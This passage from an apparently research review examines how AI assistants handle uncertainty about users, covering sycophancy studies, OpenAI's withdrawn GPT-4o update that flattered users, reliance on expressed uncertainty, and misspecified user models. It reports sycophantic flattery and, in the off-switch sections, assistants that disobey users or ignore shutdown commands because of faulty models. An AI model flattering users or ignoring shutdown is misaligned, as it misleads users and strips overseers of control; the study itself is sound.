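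The model estimates the probability of X given the evidence under three conditions: the question includes no opinion, a statement that a named third person believes X, or the user's own statement, "I believe X." Suppose X is the claim that a fund will rise this year, and the model's own figures imply a probability of 0.6. The model might give 0.6 with no opinion, 0.65 if Maria believes the claim, and 0.8 if the user does. Of the total increase, 0.05 is a response to someone believing the claim, and the other 0.15 is a response to that person being the user.

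Atwell and colleagues measured these shifts as changes in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). They tested models on moral judgments, on what different cultures find acceptable, and on how unfinished conversations would end. The last column of the table shows what the extra shift for the user would do to a probability of 50%.

| Model | Shift for a third person's opinion | Extra shift for the user's opinion | 50% would become |
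|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

All six models shifted more when the user held an opinion than when a third person did. The difference was statistically significant in all six, but very small in the two commercial models. GPT-4o mini shifted quite far when a third person held the opinion, and only slightly further when the user did. A test without the third person would have counted the whole shift as sycophancy.

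The user's opinion had a mixed effect on Bayesian error. When models gave a single direct estimate, it raised the error significantly only in the two Llama models. Some models respond too weakly to evidence, and in these tests the opinion usually pointed the same way as the evidence, so sycophancy could move a model closer to the right figure by accident. Atwell and colleagues also found that error rose when the opinion pushed a model further past the right figure, but this is necessarily true by arithmetic.

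Another weakness of this error measure is that it treats any response to an opinion as a mistake, even a justified one, because P\*(X | E) leaves out the opinion. The comparison with a third person is fairer if the user knows no more than that person, but users usually know far more about their own lives. If a user says "I believe I won't need this money for ten years", an assistant should give this belief much more weight than it would give the same guess from a stranger.

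Atwell and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. In one, they corrected the model's initial probabilities using questions with known answers, then adjusted its later probabilities to match. This reduced Bayesian error, while correcting only the initial probabilities increased it. But the adjustment multiplies the odds by the same factor in all three conditions, so the shift towards the user barely changes.

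BASIL also tested further training as a remedy, using the smallest Llama model. One method trained the model on its own most consistent answers, and the other rewarded the more consistent of two answers. The extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12 with the first method and to 0.41 with the second, and Bayesian error fell with both. However, the first method also raised the model's shift towards a third person from about zero to 0.66, so the model favoured the user much less but was more easily swayed by other people. None of the six models was a leading one even when tested, so these results are weak evidence of how the strongest current systems would respond.

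### Evidence from deployed systems

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

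OpenAI also gave too much weight to users' approval when it checked the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reaction, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release.

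The episode is evidence about a model's objectives more than its ability to make inferences. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and reports neither an experiment that isolates the cause nor a measured rate of sycophancy, so its account can't show how much later models have improved.

Data on a different kind of behaviour come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examines how often the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops to consult its user. In a sample of 500,000 sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became harder, its questions also increased faster than users' interruptions. Anthropic trains the underlying models to ask when a task is ambiguous, and grouped the reasons for stopping as follows:

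| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

At least the first and third of these concern what the user wants, so uncertainty about the user seems to account for a large share of the stops. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). A well-timed question might have prevented some of these.

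A value-of-information calculation would usually recommend asking more questions on harder tasks, but doing so is weak evidence that the agent makes such a calculation, because complex tasks contain more points at which to ask. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the figures. Claude also did the classifying. A stronger test would measure how often the user's answer changed what the agent did next, and how often the agent went wrong after failing to ask.

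## Does expressing uncertainty help users decide better?

An assistant can have accurate probabilities and still mislead if its wording doesn't convey its uncertainty or the user misreads that wording. Experiments on this problem measure trust (the user's attitude to the assistant) and reliance (what the user does with its advice). *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that the right amount of reliance depends on how accurate the advice is. Expressing uncertainty can therefore bring trust closer to the right level without improving decisions, as several experiments have found.

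### The gap between models and their readers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared language models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in them. They measured a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. Across two experiments, 301 people read answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all of which their developers have since replaced.

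In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. The models' own confidence was a useful guide to whether an answer was right, but very little of that information reached readers. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

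In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The more certain the phrase, the more confident they were, so people do understand such phrases. But they were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, readers' confidence was closer to the model's true accuracy and they were better at spotting wrong answers, but their own answers were no more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, and they would have been right 39% of the time if they had kept it. Readers could tell from the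 wording that an answer might be wrong, but they didn't know enough to find a better one.

Expressing uncertainty about the user may be more useful than expressing uncertainty about physics or history, because the user often has the missing information. If an assistant says that a share fund is suitable only for someone who won't need the money within a year, the user can check this against their own plans. Steyvers and colleagues asked only about facts, so their results don't show how much this would help.

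### Words, numbers and coloured text

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty leads to better decisions. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from a small GPT-4o model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw it for the whole answer, for each reasoning step, or for each word, with less certain words in darker red. Participants could follow links or search the web.

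| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the three displays significantly changed accuracy. The AI was right half the time, but every group agreed with it more often than that, and colouring individual words significantly increased agreement. The other two displays lowered people's confidence in their own answers but didn't change how often they agreed with the AI.

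Showing uncertainty for reasoning steps also led people to check less. They clicked links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that a clear display let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. If so, the display replaced outside checks without making people more accurate. The researchers deliberately used common methods that often leave models overconfident, so the uncertainty figures were unreliable, and better ones might have helped more.

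How an assistant phrases doubt can also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores improved people's trust but not their decisions, because people could not tell which answers with the same score were right. If a well-calibrated assistant is 70% sure of each of ten answers, about three are likely to be wrong, but the user can't tell which ones from the scores. The user can do better than accepting all ten only by having or finding a source that is right more than 70% of the time on such questions, or by not acting when a mistake would be serious.

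An assistant's stated certainty can also affect how confident people are in their own decisions. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants were 0.2 to 0.4 points more confident on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. Whether the AI was right had a smaller effect on their confidence.

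A model's stated certainty is a poor guide for users if it is inaccurate. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it used words, but in 80% when it gave a number. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models' stated confidence on a hard multiple-choice test was on average 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the confidence implied by their answer probabilities. A number can therefore be further than "I'm not sure" from what the model's own probabilities support, even though it may look more precise.

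### When any answer seems better than none

People can also respond to uncertainty by declining to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline any question. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would not be a sensible shortcut.

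In the experiment that measured confidence, 812 people each answered six questions. Some could request AI advice, and some gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
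| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

Without money at stake, people with access to the AI were correct about a third as often as people without it, and more than twice as confident. With money at stake, people with access asked for advice less often and were correct more often, but their confidence hardly changed. In a later experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

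Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model would get wrong, so these figures don't show how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use. The study also did not vary how the AI expressed doubt, so the results don't show whether "I'm not sure" would have restored people's willingness to decline. They do show that when people know little about a subject, a plausible answer from an assistant can remove doubts they would otherwise have acted on.

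### Counting the same evidence twice

A user can become overconfident even when the assistant is calibrated and the user fully understands its advice. This happens if the user treats the advice as independent of their own evidence when the two overlap, a mistake called correlation neglect.

Suppose a saver starts with even odds that they will need their money within a year. They have a secure job and no large purchases planned, which is three times as likely if they won't need the money as if they will, so they should be 75% sure they won't. They tell the assistant all this, and it correctly replies that there is a 75% chance they won't need the money. The saver treats this reply as independent evidence and multiplies the odds by three again. The odds are now nine to one, so the saver is 90% sure they won't need the money.

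With the values used earlier, someone who is 90% sure would buy the share fund. At the correct 75%, the fund is worth 0 and the savings account 3.5. The assistant stated its uncertainty accurately, but the saver still made the wrong choice because they treated its advice as new information when it wasn't. This risk is greatest for advice about the user, since much of what an assistant knows about a user comes from them.

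Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model the more general case in which the evidence overlaps only partly. A person estimates an unknown quantity, such as a fund's return next year, from their prior knowledge, their own evidence and the AI's advice. Each has a precision τ, which is higher when it is more reliable. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If T is the sum of the three precisions, a person who ignores the overlap expects an average squared error of 1/T. The actual error is

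1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

where τ_A is the precision of the AI's advice. The table sets all three precisions to 1. Without the AI, the person's error would be 0.50.

| Overlap | Error the person expects | Actual error | Error if the person allowed for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

At an overlap of 0.5, double-counting hardly affects the person's estimate but makes them much too sure of it. At 0.8, they do slightly worse with the AI than without it, while expecting to do much better. A perfect Bayesian could never do worse with the advice, because they would give the shared part no extra weight.

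Amin and colleagues prove that advice always reduces the error of a person who double-counts if the overlap is below one half. Above that level, advice improves the person's estimates only if the AI is precise enough, and otherwise makes them worse. In the example with an overlap of 0.8, the AI would need to be at least 20% more precise than the person's own evidence, and by then the AI alone would do better than the two together. A more capable AI doesn't necessarily have less overlap with the person, because it may draw more evidence from the same pool. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training AI systems to supply information people lack, and designing interfaces that separate new information from old. For example, an assistant could tell the saver that its 75% rests entirely on what they have just said.

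Their paper is theoretical, but a follow-up, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), added a measure of trust and applied the model to 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. But people gave the AI's information only about 28% of the weight a perfect Bayesian would have, and GPT-4o alone would have done better than the people it was helping. Kong and colleagues estimate that correcting this lack of trust would add about 2.6 points for GPT-4o and almost nothing for Llama. The overlap was too small to show whether people were also counting evidence twice, so the study doesn't confirm correlation neglect in AI users, though earlier experiments without AI did find it.

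These results seem to conflict with those of Marcoccia and colleagues, whose participants trusted the AI far too much. One difference may be how much people knew beforehand. Hardly anyone remembers minor details in films, so Marcoccia's participants had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the advice. When people form an initial opinion, they often give advice too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found this with AI recommendations and notes that it matches earlier research on advice from other people.

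Too little trust can protect a person who double-counts. If the saver gave the assistant's advice only 28% of its full weight, they would end up about 80% sure that they won't need the money. That is still too high, but it is below the five-sixths threshold for the fund, so they would correctly choose the account. Discounting the advice this much would hurt the saver if it came from equally strong evidence they didn't already have, because they would still choose the account when they should be 90% sure and buy the fund. Kong and colleagues conclude that the best level of trust depends on the AI's ability and on how much its information overlaps with the user's, so it would be a mistake to encourage every user to trust an accurate assistant fully.

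### Accuracy and approval

Developers who want assistants to express doubt or disagreement also need to know how users will react. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used instructions to give GPT-5.4-mini three personas. The objective persona was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. The other two were sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. A fourth version had no special instructions.

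The researchers first tested the personas on factual questions, with a simulated user who repeatedly argued for a wrong or different answer. They then recruited 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and 198 others to write two emails with feedback from the AI. Each person used only one persona.

| | Objective | No instructions | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
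|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after pressure from a simulated user | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Discussions in which the person's opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions in which the person's confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Improvement in writing (scale of 0 to 5) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

All four personas were about equally accurate, at 53% to 54%, on neutral questions without pressure. The instructions therefore changed how well the model kept to its answers under pressure more than they changed its underlying accuracy.

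People in the discussions liked the objective persona least. They rated it lower than the version without instructions by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, on five-point scales and after statistical adjustment. They also rated it lower than both sycophantic personas for respect and satisfaction. Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the version without instructions, which already agreed with users often.

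The study detected no difference in how often opinions changed or in the quality of the final emails. The email result is fairly good evidence that any difference was small, because the estimates rule out gaps from the uninstructed version of more than about 0.2 points on the five-point scale. But a language model marked the emails, and the writing task may have been too easy to reveal the benefits of franker advice. The objective persona was more likely than the uninstructed version to reduce people's confidence, although the evidence for an overall difference among the personas was borderline after correction for multiple tests. Because the discussions were about contested questions, nobody can tell whether the drop in confidence made people better calibrated.

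Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in separate tasks, and the people who rated the personas never saw them give way on a factual question, so this does not show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions also changed both the assistant's tone and its willingness to disagree. If people disliked the tone, a developer could make the assistant warmer without making it less accurate, but if they disliked the disagreement itself, the conflict between accuracy and approval would be harder to avoid.

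Either way, the results show a risk of training on user approval. Training this model to maximise satisfaction would move it away from the objective persona. It would not push the model to become more sycophantic than it already is, but it would not prevent this either. Accuracy under pressure fell from 60% in the uninstructed version to 9% in the strongly sycophantic one, with no significant loss of approval.

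Training on approval could also teach a model to understate its uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that people who compare answers during training prefer long, detailed explanations, and that models learn to sound more convincing than their confidence justifies. Greater trust may also lead users to check answers less. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that people who trusted the AI more tended to follow its advice more and use the underlying evidence less, though this is only a correlation.

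A developer could ask users how likely they think an answer is to be right, instead of whether they liked it, and then check the answer. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on one kind of question. If its confident wording leaves users 90% sure of its answers, the average squared gap between their confidence and the truth (counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0) is 0.33. If more cautious wording leaves them 60% sure, the average squared gap is 0.24. Training to reduce this gap would favour the cautious wording even if users rated the confident wording higher. This training would not ensure better decisions, so the developer would also need to test whether users knew when to look elsewhere or decline to act.

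## What happens when the assistant's model of the user is wrong?

Most of the calculations so far assumed that the assistant's user model was correct. In practice, an assistant can only estimate how people with different goals speak and act, and the real user may not match any hypothesis it considers. Statisticians call this misspecification. An assistant with a misspecified model can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still become confident of something false.

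### One wrong likelihood

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the assistant expects people with a deadline to mention it. It therefore puts the probability that they would say only "I want it to grow" at 0.1, when it is really 0.6. The assistant can also ask about the deadline, but asking reduces the user's utility by 2. The table shows how the error affects this assistant.

| | Correct model | Wrong model |
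|---|---|---|
| Probability that a user with a deadline says "I want it to grow" | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Posterior for long-term growth | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Expected utility of the fund | 1.11 | 8.18 |
| Expected utility of the account | 3.44 | 3.09 |
| Value of asking about the deadline | 5.44 | 1.59 |
| What the assistant does | Asks | Recommends the fund |
| True average value of doing this | 6.89 | 1.11 |

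The assistant uses the same probabilities to choose its advice and to decide whether to check that advice by asking a question. The error in those probabilities therefore makes the fund look safe and the question look like a waste of the user's time. The assistant expects its advice to be worth 8.18, but users get 1.11.

Only a large error causes this. Without questions, the assistant would switch to the fund at the 0.42 threshold found earlier, but when it can ask, it does so unless its estimate of the likelihood is below about 0.13. If its estimate were 0.2, a third of the true value, it would be 91% sure of growth but would still ask, and the user would do as well as with the correct model. Overestimating the likelihood does no harm here, because the assistant would ask anyway. Some gaps in a user model are also fairly harmless, such as the omission of dismissive replies from REVOIR's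 model.

### Why more data may not help

Further evidence often corrects a bad start, but only if one of the assistant's hypotheses is right. Suppose an assistant watches a user choose between a cheap and an expensive version of the same product. It considers two possible goals, which start out equally likely. Under its model, a user with goal A, spending as little as possible, would pick the cheap version 90% of the time, and a user with goal B, getting good quality, would pick it 40% of the time. The real user picks it 70% of the time out of habit, whatever their goal.

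Each cheap choice multiplies the odds of goal A by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and each expensive choice divides them by 6. If the user keeps to the 70% rate exactly, the assistant's confidence grows as follows:

| Choices seen | Cheap choices | Probability of goal A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 57% |
| 50 | 35 | 82% |
| 100 | 70 | 95% |
| 200 | 140 | 99.8% |

Neither goal explains the data. Over 200 choices, goal A predicts about 180 cheap choices and goal B predicts about 80, but the user made 140. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so it still favours goal A, which fits slightly better.

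A general result lies behind this example. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a hypothesis's predictions are from the user's real behaviour:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the true probability that the user does x, and Q(x) is the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The divergence is zero if the two always agree. It is 0.154 for goal A and 0.184 for goal B, so each choice shifts the log odds towards A by 0.030 on average. After 200 choices, the total shift is about 6.0, which makes A roughly 400 times as likely as B. If the observations are independent, this shift grows in proportion to the amount of data. The posterior therefore concentrates on whichever hypothesis has the smallest divergence, even if that divergence is large. If a correct hypothesis is on the list, its divergence is zero, so more data leads to the truth.

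The assistant's conclusion can also depend on chance. If the user had made 134 cheap choices instead of 140, the assistant would have been more than 99.99% sure of goal B. Someone who makes the cheap choice 70% of the time could easily fall six short by chance. About a third of such users would make 137 or fewer cheap choices out of 200, and the assistant would then favour B.

### How large an error is dangerous

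No designer will have a perfect model of how people behave, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct conclusions. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. Both concern a robot that picks the single goal that makes a person's behaviour most likely, without using a prior.

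The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, as with the amount someone invests. However closely we require the model to match the real person, the robot will badly misunderstand some possible person who meets that requirement. For that person, the squared error in the inferred goal is more than half the largest squared distance between any two goals under consideration, so the error can be arbitrarily large if the range of possible goals is unlimited.

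The proof constructs a person who, if they have one particular goal, is much more likely to choose amounts within certain tiny intervals than the model assumes. The intervals are so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model. But the intervals surround exactly the actions the robot happened to observe, so a robot with the correct model would have drawn a very different conclusion. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist in practice.

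The encouraging result is an upper limit on the average squared error:

E[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[D(π\* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ\* is the true goal, θ̃ is the inferred goal, π\* is the person's real behaviour and π̃ is the behaviour the robot assumes. Halving the divergence halves the limit. The reasoning is easiest to follow with plenty of data. The assumed model then fits the data best at θ̃ and less well at θ\*. The constant c describes how quickly the fit worsens as the goal moves away from θ̃. A large error in the inferred goal would therefore mean a very poor fit at θ\*, but the divergence limits how poor that fit can be.

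The limit depends on two conditions. The data must point to a unique goal, and the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as the goal changes. The second condition rules out actions that are likely under goals at both extremes but unlikely under those in between. For example, someone might choose a savings account because they dislike all risk, or because the rest of their money is already in risky shares, while a person with moderate tastes would choose something else.

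Hong and colleagues tested how errors in a robot's model of a person affect what it infers about that person's goal. They used small grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, where the robot had to infer which landing site the player was aiming for. They simulated players who were short-sighted, who misjudged the physics or who were still learning. They also recorded ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards an imitation of these people, the robot inferred the landing site more accurately. No small error in the model produced a disastrous mistake. The test with real people involved one game and a single model of all ten players, so it is weak evidence about how people talk about their finances.

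An accurate estimate of the goal also doesn't guarantee good decisions, because some situations magnify small errors. In the savings example, each percentage point of error in the posterior reduces the value of choosing between the fund and the account by at most 0.42. If a hundred times as much were at stake, an assistant using the same estimate could lose a hundred times as much.

### Misreading biases and options

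In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated larger and more realistic errors. They gave simulated people biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over random events. A robot then used exact Bayesian inference to work out what these people valued. When it assumed that they were Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions were sometimes so poor that it would have done better to ignore their behaviour and keep its prior.

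In one example, a person heads for a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A robot assumes that they considered both, so it infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to them. An adviser could make the same mistake about someone who spends money now because retirement seems remote.

If the robot knew the type of bias, in many cases it did much better than with the Boltzmann assumption, even if it misjudged the bias's strength. Most of the biases even made people's preferences easier to infer when the robot modelled the biases correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the robot learned almost nothing about their preferences. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake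 if they cared enough about speed, so watching them removed half of the robot's uncertainty.

A robot can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging caught their eye, and who never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that they like bright packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

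Suppose a user has all their money in a savings account because they have never heard of share funds. The assistant wrongly assumes that they compared the two, and models their choice using the values in the earlier table and a Boltzmann β of 1. Under this model, a long-term saver would choose the account less than once in a thousand times, so the assistant becomes 99.8% sure that the user needs the money soon and recommends the account without asking. If 70% of such users are really long-term savers, the assistant is overconfident, and its recommendation is worth 3.6 on average, compared with 6.5 for asking first.

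Freedman and colleagues ran simulations to test which errors about a person's options do the most harm. They measured harm as regret, the value lost compared with a robot that had the correct set of options. The median regret was zero in every category, because the error usually didn't change the robot's plan, but the averages varied much more. When the person had the best option and the robot overlooked only some of the others, the robot tended to be overconfident, but the average regret was only 0.04. When the robot assumed the person had extra options, it tended to be underconfident and did slightly better than with the correct set.

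The worst errors happened when the robot assumed the person had an excellent option that they didn't have and also overlooked some that they did have. Average regret was then 2.06, and in one case it reached 24.7. In these cases the person may have only bad options and choose the least bad one. If that is the worst option on the robot's list, the robot infers that the person wants the opposite of what they want. For example, it might see someone take a long path through lava because every other path open to them was worse, and conclude that they like lava and long walks. When the robot's list included everything the person could do, average regret was only 0.23, so Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers assume too many options rather than too few.

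### Users who are still learning what they like

Most methods for inferring goals assume that people already know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) simulates people who are still finding out. A person has four options, each with an unknown probability of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise giving nothing. In each of 50 rounds, the person requests an option, but the robot decides which one to use. Only the person sees the reward, so the robot has to learn from the requests.

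The researchers trained one robot for each way of learning, and another that assumed the person already knew the best option and only occasionally made mistakes. The table shows how much each robot changed the total reward compared with the person acting alone.

| How the person learns | Robot with the correct model | Robot that assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the option with the best results so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
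| Repeats a choice that paid off and otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks options in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that may prove better than they look so far | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The robot that ignored learning left people worse off than no robot in four of the five cases. It was also overconfident. After five requests, its estimate of the payoffs was worse than its prior for three of the five kinds of learner. Even the correct model slightly hurt the near-perfect learner, who needed little help. The researchers attribute this to imperfect training of the robot.

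This kind of mistake can reinforce itself. Suppose someone has bad luck with a good option early on and starts requesting a mediocre one. A robot that treats the requests as settled preferences keeps supplying the mediocre option, so the person never learns that the other is better. Their continued requests then seem to confirm the robot's view. In a variant where the robot could choose or let the person choose, a robot that modelled the person as still learning their preferences first tried all the options so that the person could compare them, then watched what they picked.

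### How a wrong model removes the reason to defer

In the off-switch game, an assistant defers because the user knows something it doesn't. A wrong model can keep the assistant from understanding what the user knows. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that takes orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The robot can either follow each order or infer the person's preferences from all the orders so far and do what seems best. They prove that with a correct model, the best robot that infers preferences never does worse on average than one that always obeys.

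In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out something the person cared about disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more often than it needed to, but it eventually learned the right preferences and still did better than one that always obeyed. The researchers therefore recommend giving a robot's model too many features rather than too few.

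An assistant may disobey a user when its model leaves out a feature the user cares about. Suppose an assistant evaluates funds only by risk and return, and the user asks for one of three funds because it is the only one that doesn't invest in weapons. On both risk and return, this fund is exactly halfway between the other two. If the assistant scores funds by adding up weighted features, this fund's score is always the average of the other two scores, so no choice of weights can make it the best. The assistant can only explain the request as a mistake, and it will recommend a different fund however often the user repeats the request.

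A wrong estimate of the user's reliability can do less damage. Milli and colleagues prove that misjudging how noisy the orders are doesn't affect a robot that uses only the single best-fitting set of preferences. The misjudgment multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number, so the robot still ranks actions in the same order. The misjudgment can affect a robot that averages over a full posterior, which is the theoretically best method, because the assumed noise determines how much the orders count relative to the prior.

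Carey shows how a programming error can make a user's instructions irrelevant. In his example, an action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe alternative is worth 1. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The assistant has these odds, but only the user knows the value. There is a one in ten chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty assistant then values the action at 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the action whatever the user orders, and the user loses 50 if θ is 1.

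This happens in 5% of cases and reduces the average by 2.5. The other 95% add at most 1.9, so the user loses on average whatever orders they give. Adding an ordinary shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty assistant has no reason to obey it. The assistant is still uncertain about θ, but this uncertainty no longer affects its decision.

The same slip would be just as damaging in the savings example. If a programmer entered the loss of 30 as a gain of 30, the fund would seem better than the account under both goals. The assistant would then gain nothing by asking about the deadline. Even if the user volunteered that they needed the money in six months, it would recommend the fund more strongly than before.

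Carey notes that a wrong prior can have the same effect. The proofs that uncertainty encourages deference assume that the assistant has a correct posterior, but an assistant with the wrong formula or prior may never reach one.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is desirable or a flaw that such assistants sometimes ignore shutdown commands, with Milli and colleagues on one side and Carey on the other. They disagree less than this suggests, because although Milli and colleagues want robots to use their own judgment about orders in the long term, they say that designers should favour obedience for as long as the robots' models are unreliable.

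### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases

A natural response is to have the assistant learn people's biases along with their goals, but it can't distinguish the two from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showing that any pattern of behaviour can result from many different combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it.

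The Boltzmann formula gives a simple example, because it depends only on β multiplied by Q, the action's value to the user. Reversing the signs of both leaves the product unchanged, but the formula now describes someone who wants the opposite and tends to choose what is worst for them. Both people would behave identically in every situation, so their Kullback-Leibler divergences are always equal, and no amount of data can change the assistant's relative probabilities for the two. Watching the person in a new situation, which can sometimes make up for a shortage of evidence, would not help here.

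Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even with a reasonable preference for simple explanations, an observer can't distinguish the true combination from others that would lead to very harmful decisions. The reversed person is implausible, but a preference for simplicity doesn't rule that case out, because reversing two signs adds almost nothing to the length of a description. Real human biases take a long time to describe, so the simplest account may be that people want exactly what they get. On that account, someone who bought a share fund without understanding the risk, and then lost the money they needed for rent, wanted to lose it.

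Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs some assumptions about what counts as a mistake or a preference, and can't derive them from observation alone. It might assume, for example, that people would rather not lose their savings, or that regret usually indicates an error. An assistant still needs assumptions if it asks the user, because an answer is also behaviour, and the assistant must assume that people usually understand the question and answer honestly.

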